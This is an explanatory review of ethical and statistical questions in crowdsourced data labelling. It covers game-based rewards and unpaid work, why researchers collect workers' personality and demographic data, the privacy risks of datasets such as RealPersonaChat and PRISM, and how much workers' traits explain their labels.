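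The only personal information Wordsmith needed was how many images the player had completed. Feyisetan and colleagues nevertheless planned to add demographics and task history to the model, to see whether certain rewards work better on certain groups. Maddalena and colleagues suggest letting workers switch the game elements on or off themselves. This requires no profile, and workers' own choices are probably a better guide to what suits them than a questionnaire.

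### The addiction argument

In *Internet-based crowdsourcing and research ethics*, Graber and Graber (2013) argued that research games can harm their players. Their example was Foldit, in which volunteers fold proteins and whose players had helped work out the structure of a protein from a monkey virus. According to Shmueli and colleagues' summary, the medical part of the argument is that a reward in a game releases dopamine, a brain chemical involved in motivation, and that this could lead to addiction. Graber and Graber also argued that such projects manipulate people into continuing and use them as experimental subjects. They concluded that an ethics board should review such research.

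The argument is weakest in linking dopamine to addiction, because many ordinary pleasures release dopamine and few people become addicted to them. Evidence from crowd work is thin. *How addiction fuels innovation* reports interviews with 20 Chinese crowdworkers and a survey in two waves. Workers who reported more game features on their platforms also reported more signs of addiction to the work. The survey can't establish that the game features caused the addiction, since people who spend all day on a platform may notice its game features more. Workers who scored higher on addiction also reported more innovative behaviour, so the addiction questions may partly have measured enthusiasm.

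Outside crowd work, *No effect of short term exposure to gambling like reward systems* tested people who played a candy-matching game for up to 20 minutes and found no effect on how much risk they took afterwards. Twenty minutes is too short to test for addiction, which develops over weeks or months.

Game elements don't seem to have a strong pull on the average person in the crowd-work experiments, as most people who saw an offer of points in Qrowdsmith didn't finish the 11 photos. But a few people may still find it hard to stop. One Wordsmith player labelled 540 images in a task that paid 10 cents for the first 11. The experiments mostly measured output, so their results don't show who was having fun and who had a problem.

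When people decided to leave, Wordsmith made offers to change their minds and recorded which ones worked. This is an experiment on human behaviour, which is a reason for ethics review even if nobody gets addicted, and Graber and Graber's point about manipulation applies to it. Review needn't prevent such research. Maddalena and colleagues obtained approval from King's College London, and their participants read an information sheet and agreed to a consent form before they started.

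However, an ethics board can only review what the researcher controls, and the targets on MTurk's Daily Goals Dashboard applied to every task on the platform, even those with plain designs. Shmueli and colleagues mention the dashboard alongside the addiction argument for this reason, but cite no evidence that it harmed anyone. The targets might even have helped some people stop. Feyisetan and colleagues cite studies in which workers quit after reaching a goal they had set themselves, even when they could have earned more. Someone who needs $60 by the evening will also probably aim for that amount even without a dashboard.

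### Unpaid play and rankings

There is better evidence that games get people to work for free. In the first experiment, the average Wordsmith player labelled 32 images for 2 cents, the advertised pay for one image. At that rate, the player would have earned 64 cents.

Schrier (2021), in *The Ethics of Citizen Science and Knowledge Games*, reviews the debate over whether such games exploit their players. One argument is that voluntary work becomes a problem when it is unclear who benefits or when it serves goals the person doesn't share, and that calling the work "fun" makes this harder to notice. Foldit's players can at least see that they are helping science. The argument is stronger for crowdsourcing platforms, where people come to earn money and often know little about the requester.

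The designers' main reply is that nobody had to continue. Wordsmith's players could skip images or quit at any time, and needed to label only one image to earn their 2 cents. Feyisetan and colleagues argue that game features could make such work fairer and more rewarding. Eickhoff and colleagues describe their payments as closer to advertising costs than wages, and think their game attracts people who mainly want entertainment. Their survey gives this some support, since workers who preferred the game reported an average income of $45,000, compared with $20,000 for those who preferred the ordinary task.

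This is a reasonable reply if players can see where the paid part ends. Qrowdsmith showed this simply, with a progress bar for the required photos and a separate counter for the extra ones. Schrier lists other ways to repay players, including money, credit in publications, a share in the intellectual property and education, but notes that some projects can only go ahead with unpaid work. That claim is more convincing from a volunteer science project than from a company that already pays for labels.

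Rankings can encourage some people and discourage others. Schrier cites research suggesting that badges, scores and leaderboards may deter some people from taking part in science projects. Another study in the same review found that men and younger people respond more to such rewards, while women and older people are more interested in the work itself. Maddalena and colleagues cite evidence that volunteers do less when other people's scores look out of reach. Their own scoreboard shows most players only the three people just above them and the four just below, which is sensible given this evidence, whether or not they chose the design for that reason. The 2026 game had no leaderboard.

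A ranking on a paid platform would be more serious if workers could lose work because of a low position. In these experiments, rank affected only status within the game, so the results can't show how much pressure workers would feel in that situation.

### Play that hides data collection

Eickhoff and colleagues didn't tell players that they were judging web pages for relevance, because they wanted to avoid an "aftertaste" of work. This was fairly harmless, since the data were about web pages. Schrier discusses a more delicate case, a phone game called *Play to Cure: Genes in Space*, made for a British cancer charity. Players flew a spaceship to collect a fuel called Element Alpha, which represented breast cancer data, and their routes helped researchers find abnormalities. The charity had its data analysed within months. But the theme put some distance between the players and what they were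 working on, and the patients may not have expected their data to be presented as space fuel.

Pokémon Go, the phone game that places cartoon creatures in real streets, is a much larger example, although its players are customers, not crowdworkers. In 2020 its developer, Niantic, began offering players in-game items for filming local landmarks. It told them the scans would help build 3D maps for augmented reality, which overlays digital objects on a camera's view of the world. In November 2024 Niantic announced that it was using scans to build a "large geospatial model", an AI system meant to understand physical places. After critical news coverage, it added a note saying that scanning was optional and that just walking around and playing didn't train the model.

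In March 2025 Niantic agreed to sell its games, including Pokémon Go, to the game company Scopely for $3.5 billion, and moved its mapping technology into a new company, Niantic Spatial. A year later, MIT Technology Review reported that Niantic Spatial was helping Coco Robotics' delivery robots navigate, using a model trained on about 30 billion images from players.

Some headlines claimed that players had trained the robots "unknowingly", which is partly fair. People who scanned a statue knew they were filming it, and Niantic had told them it was making maps, but they couldn't have known in 2020 that a separate company would use the maps to guide delivery robots. Schrier describes the general problem of organisations collecting data for one purpose and later selling or reusing it for another. Schrier also cites research that most participants in volunteer science don't want a company to get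 their data.

Schrier's review also includes remedies, such as collecting only the data a project needs and letting players hide, change or delete what they have contributed. The Qrowdsmith experiment suggests that explaining a project to players need not greatly reduce the work they do, though designers may worry that too much explanation will spoil the game. Its workers knew they were taking part in a scientific study, and in every version at least 96 out of 100 still did extra photos for free.

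## Why do researchers ask workers about personality, gender, age and education?

Requesters need information about workers to adapt a game to them, but requesters who don't run games also ask workers about themselves. Some want to predict a trait or use it to predict something else. Others want to describe the speakers in a collection of conversations, find out why workers disagree, choose who does the work, or build a program that answers as a particular person would. The reason largely determines how much a requester needs to ask and whether anyone else needs to see the answers.

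### Predicting traits and preferences

Marketers want to know which brands a person prefers. In *Using Personal Traits For Brand Preference Prediction*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2015) tested whether personality could predict this. They asked 1,207 MTurk workers in the United States 50 questions about the Big Five traits, 21 about values and 35 about needs such as closeness or excitement. Workers also gave their gender, age, marital status, education, income, city and state, said whether they had children, and rated 22 brands from "love" to "hate". The researchers asked some questions twice in different words and dropped the 190 workers whose answers contradicted each other or were otherwise invalid.

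In a second survey, 659 people, most of them MTurk workers, rated the same brands and gave their Twitter names instead of filling in questionnaires. A program collected up to 3,200 tweets per person, counted the words in psychological categories and estimated the person's traits from the counts. It also estimated 30 finer traits, including anger and depression, that the first survey was too short to measure.

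The researchers then trained models to predict whether each person liked, disliked or felt neutral about a brand. Using only traits, the models scored 0.56 with traits from the questionnaire and 0.53 with traits from tweets, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Those scores are probably too low to be of much use to a business. The traits were more useful for ranking competing brands. With the questionnaire traits, the average correlation between the predicted and real rankings was 0.31, compared with 0.19 for a method that gave everyone the same ranking.

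Yang and colleagues concluded that businesses could find and target customers on social media without costly questionnaires. The workers therefore helped test a tool meant to be used on people who would never be surveyed.

Shimei Pan, who worked on that paper, also studied how to adapt adverts to customers. Ding and Pan (2016), in *Personalized Emphasis Framing for Persuasive Message Generation*, gave 836 MTurk workers the same personality and values questionnaires, then asked other workers to act as advertisers. Each advertiser received the details of an invented car and one of the 836 people to sell it to, chose one feature to emphasise, such as safety or luxury, and wrote a message. The advertiser then did the same for someone with an opposite profile.

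Next, 145 new workers took the questionnaires and compared two of these messages, one written for a person like them and one for that person's opposite. The matching message was chosen by 77 workers and the other by 68, which is not a significant difference.

Ding and Pan then tried to learn the pattern directly from 594 workers, who took the questionnaires and ranked eight car features by importance. Workers who valued status and personal success cared more about luxury, and those who valued tradition and stability cared more about safety. The researchers tested 80 links between a trait and a feature. Eight passed the usual 5 percent threshold, where chance alone would produce about four. Five of those also passed a 0.5 percent threshold, so some of the links are probably real.

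Ding and Pan's final model ranks a car's features by how good they are and uses the buyer's traits to break ties and near-ties. It matched the top choice of 38 new workers 62 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for a version that broke ties at random. However, they report the result for the settings that worked best, which probably overstates the model's accuracy.

In other studies, the program has to predict the trait itself. Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea (2015), in *Experiments in Open Domain Deception Detection*, asked 512 MTurk workers to write seven one-sentence lies and seven one-sentence truths on any subject. They also asked demographic questions, hoping that detecting the age and gender of people who lie online could improve parental controls and spam filters.

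The researchers' best program could tell a worker's lies from the same worker's truths 69.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. It was much worse at predicting the writer's gender and age. Its best result for gender was 63 percent, compared with 58 percent for always answering "female". For age, it had to predict which side of 35 a worker was on, and it was barely better than always choosing the larger group.

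The weak results do little to protect these workers, because the true statements they wrote are often about their own lives. One example in the paper describes a woman who had graduated ten years earlier and still couldn't find a good job. Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea made the dataset public, so anyone can read its 7,168 sentences.

### Describing the speakers in a conversation

Chatbots can sound inconsistent without a defined persona, so researchers collect conversations between people with known characteristics. Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, did this without asking workers about themselves. MTurk workers wrote 1,155 short profiles, and then pairs of workers chatted in character, each using a randomly assigned profile. The resulting dataset, PersonaChat, contains 10,907 conversations.

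An assigned profile gives workers some privacy, as the fantasy characters in LIGHT do, though people often mix in details from their own lives. In an interview for *When Crowd Meets Persona* (2023), which describes a similar project, one participant said the persona was "about 60 percent similar to my real identity" and found it hard to pretend to be a painter.

In *RealPersonaChat*, Yamashita, Inoue and colleagues (2023) argued that assigned profiles make conversations unnatural, and built a Japanese dataset in which people talk as themselves. They recruited 233 people through an agency and gave them five questionnaires, totalling 181 questions, on the Big Five, social skills, closeness to others, temperament and how people adjust their behaviour to a situation. Participants also gave their gender, age, education, employment status and region, and wrote ten sentences describing themselves.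 They then chatted in pairs about whatever they liked, averaging about 120 conversations each.

The researchers compared these conversations with the Japanese version of PersonaChat. After adjusting for profile length, they found that words from a speaker's own profile made up about 3 percent of the words in the new dataset and about 14 percent in the older one. People apparently mention their hobbies less when they talk as themselves. Outside readers found the new conversations more satisfying (4.29 against 4.03 out of 5), but were worse at choosing which of two profiles belonged to a speaker (61 percent correct against 82 percent).

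Readers could hardly judge personality from a single conversation either. When they filled in a short Big Five questionnaire on a speaker's behalf, the correlation with the speaker's own scores ranged from −0.09 to 0.17, where 0 means no relation. The speakers' own answers therefore added information that a reader of one chat would not have had. Some patterns did appear over many chats. For example, extraverted speakers tended to use more phrases containing "I".

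Outsiders can download nearly all of this. According to nu-dialogue's *Dataset Card for RealPersonaChat*, the project's page on a data-sharing site, each speaker's record has 28 personality scores, the ten self-descriptions, an age band, education, employment status and home prefecture. A code links the record to the speaker's conversations, most of which include the time of every message. One persona printed in the paper gives the region where the speaker has always lived, an unusual skill the speaker teaches and a child's school year.

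Yamashita and colleagues had approval from Nagoya University's ethics committee, told participants not to include names or addresses, and obtained their agreement to publication. The dataset card asks users not to identify anyone or impersonate any speaker, and to respect people who don't want others to infer their traits. But the data have a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt them, so these requests probably depend on goodwill.

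### Finding out whose views a dataset holds

When workers disagree about whether a comment is offensive, a requester can take a majority vote and publish one label. Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021), in *Whose Ground Truth?*, argue that this can remove the views of minorities and information about the task itself. They cite evidence that, among people who have experienced online abuse, women are more likely than men to call it abuse. If most of the workers are men, a majority vote may hide that difference, and a program trained on the labels will learn the men's view.

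To find out whether this has happened, a researcher needs to know something about who gave each label. Kirk and colleagues (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024) built PRISM, a large dataset, for this purpose. They wanted to know whose preferences language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn when companies train them on people's ratings. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific, including British and American groups of 300 people each that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity.

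Participants first filled in a survey about their background and their use of chatbots. They also wrote a few sentences on how an AI system should behave, which the researchers called a "constitution", and described their own values. Then they talked to language models, sometimes about controversial subjects, and scored the replies. The model whose first reply scored highest continued the conversation and gave two replies to score at each turn. The 8,011 conversations contain 68,371 scored replies.

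If the average score favours a cautious answer about divorce, for example, researchers can check whether people of different ages or from different countries agreed. Each rating has a code that links it to the participant's profile. Researchers need evidence for each task to know whether such traits explain much of the disagreement.

Knowing who labelled a dataset also helps people who use it later. In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, which are standard descriptions to accompany language datasets. One part describes the people who labelled the data, including their age, gender, ethnicity and native language. Denton and colleagues recommend a documentation framework of this kind and suggest publishing totals for the whole group of workers. For example, someone planning to use a hate-speech dataset in Nigeria could learn that nobody from Nigeria had labelled it.

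Not every task needs this information. Denton and colleagues point out that a company that wants workers to apply its written rules on offensive posts may not want them to rely on their own experience. Such a company would have less reason to ask about their backgrounds, though people can still read the same rule differently.

### Choosing who does the work

Requesters also ask about traits before the task to decide who may do it, sometimes for practical reasons. Yang and colleagues accepted only people in the United States for their MTurk surveys, since others might not know the brands. RealPersonaChat needed native Japanese speakers who typed fast, and balanced its participants by gender and age as far as possible. PRISM's British and American quotas served a similar purpose, because people who happen to be online represent a country poorly.

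Another reason is to find workers with expertise that comes from experience. Denton and colleagues suggest choosing workers from the communities that a system will affect most. They cite a 2016 study in which including the judgements of feminist and antiracist activists produced better hate-speech models, and a 2019 study of tweets by young people in Chicago, where knowledge of local language and gang activity mattered. They warn that such experience doesn't always match demographic categories, since a woman is not necessarily a feminist activist.

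A more accurate question can therefore be more intrusive. Many people will tell a stranger their gender, but fewer will want to say that they have experienced harassment or belong to a political movement. Choosing workers for their experience can also mean that people who have been hurt by something spend hours reading about it. Shmueli and colleagues note that labelling violent or hateful text can cause distress, and that the amount depends on how sensitive the worker is to such content.

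Screening can also reveal information about people who never do the task, such as someone who answers ten questions and is then rejected for being the wrong age. A requester can avoid most of this by asking only the question that decides who qualifies and deleting the answers of people who don't.

Traits could also help requesters form teams. RealPersonaChat contains conversations between 1,572 different pairs, and Yamashita and colleagues note that it allows comparisons of personality combinations. They let people talk freely, but a requester who found that certain combinations work well could use personality scores to assign partners. Workers would then have reason to worry about their scores, especially if a low score meant fewer partners and less work.

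### Simulating a particular person

Researchers have recently begun using survey answers to build "digital twins", programs meant to answer as a particular person would. A researcher gives a language model all of a person's survey answers, asks it a new question and compares its reply with the person's own. If the replies match often enough, companies might test prices or adverts on the twins, and social scientists might try out experiments on them before paying real people.

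Toubia and colleagues (2025) built a public dataset for this, *Twin-2K-500*. Over four rounds, they asked more than 2,000 people in the United States roughly 500 questions on demographics, personality, thinking skills and economic choices. The last round repeated some earlier questions, because people don't always give the same answer twice. A twin is about as good as it can be when it matches a person's answers as often as the person repeats them.

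Simulating a person takes much more information about them than the other uses do. A company checking whether older workers rate jokes differently needs only each worker's age and ratings. A digital twin becomes more convincing with each extra fact, so the researcher always has a reason to ask another question.

Researchers can also reuse data collected for other purposes. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the PRISM data in experiments on fitting language models to individual preferences, with both human and simulated users. RealPersonaChat has thousands of messages from some speakers, along with their self-descriptions, which is probably why its card asks users not to impersonate anyone.

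### When the worker is the object of study

PRISM and Yang's brand survey both ask for a lot of personal information. In PRISM, researchers use workers' traits to interpret their judgements of a chatbot's replies, whereas the brand survey studies the workers' own character and preferences. Prediction and simulation both make the worker the object of study, which raises two problems that are less serious when traits only explain ratings.

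Once a program has learned to estimate traits from tweets, its owner can run it on anyone who tweets, including people who never took part in the research. The workers agreed to let the researchers read their tweets, but nobody asked the millions of other users whom Yang and colleagues mention as possible targets. A worker who is happy to take part may still not want to help build a tool for profiling strangers.

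Simulation can expose what an individual worker chose to withhold. A worker can skip a survey question about how they vote, but anyone with their published answers can use them to simulate the worker and predict the missing answer. The prediction may be wrong, and a wrong prediction can also harm the worker if someone links it to them.

Still, predicting or adapting to a trait isn't always against people's interests. Ding and Pan describe an earlier system called STOP, which used a four-page questionnaire about smoking to write personal letters encouraging people to quit. A chatbot that follows its user's stated wishes also adapts to personal information. These systems are technically similar to the car adverts, but the adverts benefit the seller, and the buyer may not know that the message depends on their personality. Who benefits, and whether people know how their information is used,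 seems to matter more than the use of a personality score.

Explaining disagreement also raises this problem to some extent. A researcher who compares how older and younger people rate jokes is studying those people, which makes it harder to argue under US research rules that the workers are only helpers and not human subjects. In this case, though, the researcher can usually answer the question by comparing groups, without knowing what any one worker is like.

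These distinctions are also hard to maintain once a dataset is published. Yamashita and colleagues described real speakers mainly to make conversations more natural, though they also planned to train a model to estimate personality. *Enhancing Personality Recognition in Dialogue by Data Augmentation* (2024) then used their dataset to do this. It found that 233 speakers were too few for a program to judge new people reliably, and proposed a way to increase the diversity of speakers artificially. PRISM was created to find out whose views shape AI systems, and is now also used to personalise them.

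### Documenting workers without exposing them

The advice to record who labelled a dataset and the duty to protect those people can conflict. The datasets described above have settled it in very different ways:

| Study | What the researchers published |
|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Totals and model scores |
| Ding and Pan | Totals and model scores |
| Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea | The lies and truths, in a public dataset with demographic data |
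| RealPersonaChat | Each speaker's trait scores, self-descriptions, demographics and conversations |
| PRISM | Each person's ratings, linked by a code to a detailed profile |
| Twin-2K-500 | Each person's survey answers |

Neither Yang and colleagues nor Ding and Pan mention releasing individual answers. Keeping the answers private protects workers best, but it stops other researchers from checking the results for mistakes. The other four datasets allow such checks, but the workers' only protection is that their names are left out.

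As a middle course, Denton and colleagues recommend publishing each worker's individual labels and, separately, totals that describe the group. A reader could then see that one worker disagreed with the rest and that 60 percent of the workers were women, but not whether the one who disagreed was a woman. This is safer than publishing full profiles, but it prevents readers from testing whether gender was related to the disagreement. Even totals can describe an individual when the group is small, as when only one of the 14 people hired to label Indonesian comments was Javanese.

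A large sample protects workers' privacy less when researchers divide it into small groups. PRISM has 1,500 participants, but 600 belong to the British and American census samples. The other 900 average at most about 12 people for each of the remaining 73 countries. Age and gender divide these groups further, and participants also wrote about their values in their own words.

Researchers who want to know only whether groups differ could compare the groups themselves and publish the result for each group that is large enough, without releasing workers' profiles. RealPersonaChat's age bands are a smaller step in the same direction. But a group comparison answers only the questions the researchers thought of. *PRISM-X* could not have used PRISM to study individual preferences if Kirk and colleagues had published only averages.

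## How much of the data do these personal traits explain?

Most reasons for asking workers about themselves depend on their traits being related to the labels they give. Statisticians measure the strength of this relation as the share of variance in the labels that the traits explain. For numerical ratings, variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, shows how widely the ratings spread.

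If equal numbers of women and men rate how offensive a comment is, and the women's average is 0.2 standard deviations higher, each group's average is 0.1 standard deviations from the overall average. Gender then explains 0.1 squared, or 1 percent, of the variance. The other 99 percent comes from differences among women and among men, so guessing each worker's rating from their gender would be hardly more accurate than guessing the overall average every time.

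The same gap can still change a comment's label. Suppose workers mark the comment as offensive if it seems worse to them than some threshold, and the overall average is exactly at that threshold. About 54 percent of the women and 46 percent of the men will then mark it. A panel of 101 women would call it offensive about 79 percent of the time, and a panel of 101 men about 21 percent. If the average is two standard deviations below the threshold, about 3 percent of women and 2 percent of men will mark the comment, and neither panel will call it offensive.

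### Background and labels

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured the share of variance for ten datasets of subjective labels. They wanted to know whether a language model could imitate a worker's labels if it was told about the worker's background, which can work only if background matters. For each dataset, they predicted the labels from the workers' traits while allowing each text to have its own average. They did the same for how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election. Some of the results were:

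| What people judged | Explained by the person's traits | Explained by the text | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness of emails | 1.4% | 44.0% | 54.6% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% |
| Toxicity of 626 tweets | 4.5% | 56.6% | 38.9% |
| Irony in social media posts | 9.1% | 19.8% | 71.1% |
| Toxicity of 106,035 comments | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |
| Vote for president | 71.9% | – | 28.1% |

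The 10.6 percent figure was the highest for any labelling task. Like the election survey, that dataset recorded workers' attitudes and habits, while most of the others had only demographics. Hu and Collier think that traits predict votes so well because American politics is polarised, and that judging a tweet leaves more room for personal interpretation. Their method adds up the effect of each trait separately and ignores combinations of traits, so the figures may be somewhat too low.

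They suggested that some of the unexplained variance might come from personality or from moral and political beliefs, which the datasets rarely recorded. Other researchers have measured both.

### Personality

Kazai, Kamps and Milic-Frayling (2012) asked in *The Face of Quality in Crowdsourcing Relevance Labels* whether workers' personality and demographics were related to their accuracy. MTurk workers judged whether book pages fitted a search topic, and the researchers checked the answers against existing labels. One version of the task paid $0.50, had trap questions and admitted only workers with a good record. A simpler version paid $0.25 and had fewer checks. In both, workers answered a ten-question Big Five test and gave their location, gender, age, education and reading habits.

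Among all 263 workers, accuracy had a correlation of 0.24 with openness and 0.21 with conscientiousness. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained, so openness explained about 6 percent of the variance in accuracy and conscientiousness about 4 percent. Age had a correlation of 0.17 with accuracy and explained about 3 percent. Education had no significant relation to accuracy, and people who read books often were slightly more accurate.

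These figures pool two quite different groups of workers. Most workers in the better-paid version were in America, while most in the simpler one were in Asia and were younger. Age was not significantly related to accuracy within either version, so the pooled result may mostly reflect who chose which task. Women did better than men in the better-paid version and worse in the simpler one. The personality results held only in the better-paid version. The paper reports correlations of 0.23 and 0.34 for the simpler version as insignificant, but correlations that large would normally be significant with 146 workers, so the numbers may be p-values.

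Location had the strongest relation to accuracy. Workers in Asia did worse, and Kazai and colleagues suggest that some lacked the language skills for the task. If so, a short reading test would have been a better and less personal filter than asking where people live. Kazai and colleagues describe the ideal workers for this kind of task as "open and conscientious middle-aged females in the US" who read regularly, but their own results for age and gender are too unstable to support that profile.

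Later evidence gives little reason to select workers this way. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that crowdworkers' political knowledge, news reading, education and time spent on the survey did not reliably predict the quality of their labels. The sample was modest, so the test could have missed a weak effect, and education was the only one of these factors also included in the 2012 study. The motivational profiles that Gamboa and colleagues collected in 2022 were not significantly related to performance either.

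In *P1SCO* (Cercas Curry, De Francisci Morales and Aiello, 2026), personality correlated only weakly with judgements that have no correct answer. The study recruited 543 people in Britain and the United States through Prolific and gave them the same ten-question test. Each person then read 50 comments from Instagram, YouTube and Reddit and marked which of ten social meanings, such as support, conflict or romance, they saw in each. The platform a comment came from had the strongest effect on the labels. Gender, age and education had modest effects. Men, for example, ticked more meanings per comment than women.

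A ten-question test measures each trait with only two questions, which makes any real relation look weaker than it is. Even so, personality probably doesn't account for much of the variance that Hu and Collier couldn't explain.

### Attitudes

Attitudes explain much more of the data, at least when they concern the subject of the texts. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 MTurk workers in the United States rate 15 posts. Five were racist towards Black people, five contained swearing, and five were harmless posts in African American English, a dialect that software often wrongly flags as toxic. The workers also answered questions about their politics, race and gender, and about seven attitudes.

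The table shows how closely each trait was related to a worker's average racism rating for the five racist posts. The last column gives the square of each correlation, and the gap between women and men converted in the same way as the example above.

| Worker's trait | Relation to racism ratings | Approximate share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | Correlation −0.57 | 33% |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | Correlation 0.53 | 28% |
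| Support for free offensive speech | Correlation −0.47 | 22% |
| Conservative politics | Correlation −0.44 | 19% |
| Empathy | Correlation 0.29 | 8% |
| Gender | Women higher by 0.34 standard deviations | 3% |
| Race (Black or White) | Not significant | – |

The shares overlap and can't be added up, since people who hold one of these attitudes often hold others.

The 33 percent for racist beliefs seems to conflict with the 4.5 percent that Hu and Collier found for the 626 tweets. Those tweets come from a larger study by the same team, in which each of the 173 workers rated only some of the posts. One reason for the gap is that Sap's figure is for each worker's average over five posts, and averaging removes some of the randomness in single ratings. Another is that conservative workers tended to rate the racist posts as less toxic and the posts in African American English as more toxic. These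 differences partly cancel out in a calculation that gives conservatism one effect across all posts.

These differences can affect the software people use. Sap and colleagues compared the workers' ratings with the scores of Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. For racist posts, the detector's scores were closer to the ratings of workers who scored high on racist beliefs.

Unsurprisingly, a question about racism predicts how people rate racist posts, since the two measure nearly the same thing. The overlap was even clearer when *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analyzed four datasets of harmful language. In one of them, the only worker characteristics that mattered by themselves in all three samples were whether the worker was fine with seeing the comment and whether they wanted it removed, and asking those questions is more or less collecting the label again.

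Attitude questions are also more intrusive than demographic ones. Few people mind telling a stranger their age, but many would object to filling in a racism scale, and the people whose answers are most relevant have the most reason to lie.

### Predicting one worker's labels

Researchers have also tested the value of traits by training a program to predict each worker's labels and checking whether demographics improve its predictions. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) did this with 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 workers. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. For example, white workers may be more likely on average to call African American English toxic, but many white workers aren't.

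Their basic program had a separate part for each worker, trained on that worker's labels. They added a part shared by each group, such as all women or all workers aged 25 to 34, and tried this for gender, age, education and sexual orientation. For comparison, they built a version that assigned workers to groups at random. Neither version was significantly better than the basic program. On men's labels, the basic program scored 68.0 out of 100, the version with real groups 67.7 and the version with random groups 67.6.

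This was a hard test for demographics because the program had already seen how each worker labelled other comments. A requester has no past labels for a new worker. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues also covered this case in *Beyond Demographics* (2025). They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, on 147,297 labels by 2,614 workers for five tasks, including judging how polite emails are and whether a chatbot conversation is safe.

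Age, gender, race and education somewhat improved the program's predictions of how workers in its training data would label new texts. A number identifying each worker improved them much more, and adding demographics to that number gave no substantial further gain. Demographics hardly helped the program predict labels by workers who were not in its training data.

Among familiar workers, demographics helped most when a person's combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data. Workers with common combinations showed no consistent gain. The program had apparently used the four facts as a kind of worker ID and learned little about how they affect labels. This also matters for privacy, because it shows that four ordinary facts can single out a worker in a dataset.

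Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study that disagrees, in which demographics improved predictions and worker IDs made them worse. But in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues also found that, across four large datasets, a program predicted a worker's ratings best when it saw examples of their earlier ones. Demographics helped little except in a survey of political opinions, where party affiliation was a strong predictor.

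*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which a program needed only a few of a worker's labels on highly controversial texts to beat a general model by a wide margin.

A requester who uses past labels learns about the worker without asking any personal questions. Sorensen and colleagues had a language model read each worker's ratings and write a short description of the values behind them. These descriptions kept more than 70 percent of the useful information in the ratings. A worker who only rated chatbot replies could therefore end up with a written profile of their moral views.

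To reduce this risk, Sorensen and colleagues suggest sorting workers into a few groups with similar values. For chatbot safety ratings and political opinions, eight groups worked roughly as well as individual profiles. A requester could therefore keep each worker's group number and delete the profile, though someone would first have to assign the worker to a group.

### Differences that an average can hide

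The safety ratings came from DICES, which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues designed for comparing groups (*DICES Dataset*, 2023). It contains conversations in which people deliberately provoked a chatbot into unsafe replies. In the more balanced of its two parts, 123 people in the United States judged the same 350 conversations, and the researchers removed 19 of these people for careless work. They aimed for equal numbers in each of 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity, but 49 of the 104 people who remained were in the youngest of the three age groups. Because everyone judged the same conversations, a difference between groups can't be due to their seeing different items, as it can in most datasets, where three to five people judge each item.

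The crowd's majority label differed from the label of Google's own safety experts for 34 percent of the conversations. In nearly all of these cases, the expert labeled the conversation unsafe and the crowd labeled it safe. Among the ethnic groups, Latino raters agreed with each other most by one measure and White raters by two others. Multiracial raters agreed least by those two measures, but there were only 13 of them.

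*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), which also studied safety ratings, found that ethnicity had no effect by itself but did when combined with gender or with how harmful the conversation was. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. If a requester recorded both groups only as "Asian", these differences could cancel out, and the requester might conclude that ethnicity didn't matter.

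In October 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues reanalysed DICES and two other datasets in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*. No single demographic trait explained more than 6.2 percent of the disagreement about the same text, and in DICES none explained more than 1.7 percent. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups. This fits the earlier results, since a trait that matters only in combination with another will explain little by itself.

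Wang and colleagues also explain why demographics can look useless for individuals and useful for groups. They treat each label as the sum of three parts:

label = general opinion of the text + shift for the worker's group + the worker's own deviation

A worker's own deviation is usually the largest source of disagreement, but it averages out over many workers. If a group's average combines n independent labels, the variance of this random part falls to 1/n of its original size, while the group's shift stays the same. In the earlier example, 54 percent of women and 46 percent of men marked the comment, a gap of 8 percentage points. A single yes-or-no label has a standard deviation of about 50 points, much larger than the gap. The average of 2,500 labels has a standard deviation of about 1 point, which makes the gap easy to see.

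Their experiments with language models followed this pattern. Models trained on the labels predicted individual labels slightly worse when given demographic information. But when the researchers averaged the predictions for each text and compared them with the average human label, the squared error fell from 0.120 to 0.075 with demographic information.

Some of this improvement may come from reminding the models that readers differ, rather than from knowledge about particular groups. Without demographics, the models tended to assume too much agreement. For 37 percent of the texts, they predicted that fewer than one worker in ten would be offended, but this was true of only 17 percent. With demographics and instructions to reason about them, the models made this prediction for 26 percent. A requester wouldn't need real workers' profiles to give such a reminder.

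The gains were also larger for divisive texts. In about 17 percent of the texts, between 40 and 60 percent of workers had chosen the label "offensive". In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) reached a similar conclusion about hate speech. Their program uses demographics mainly when its prediction from the text alone is uncertain, and it improved most on texts that people disagreed about.

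Which traits matter can also depend on the content of the text. Maurer and colleagues found no clear effect of any demographic trait by itself in the first two datasets. But hateful words affected older workers' ratings more than younger workers', and in another dataset women seemed to rate comments with sexual slurs against women as more toxic. Such findings need checking on new people, because when the researchers split 4,309 workers into two similar halves and analysed each, only about half of the effects appeared in both.

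### What this means for collecting traits

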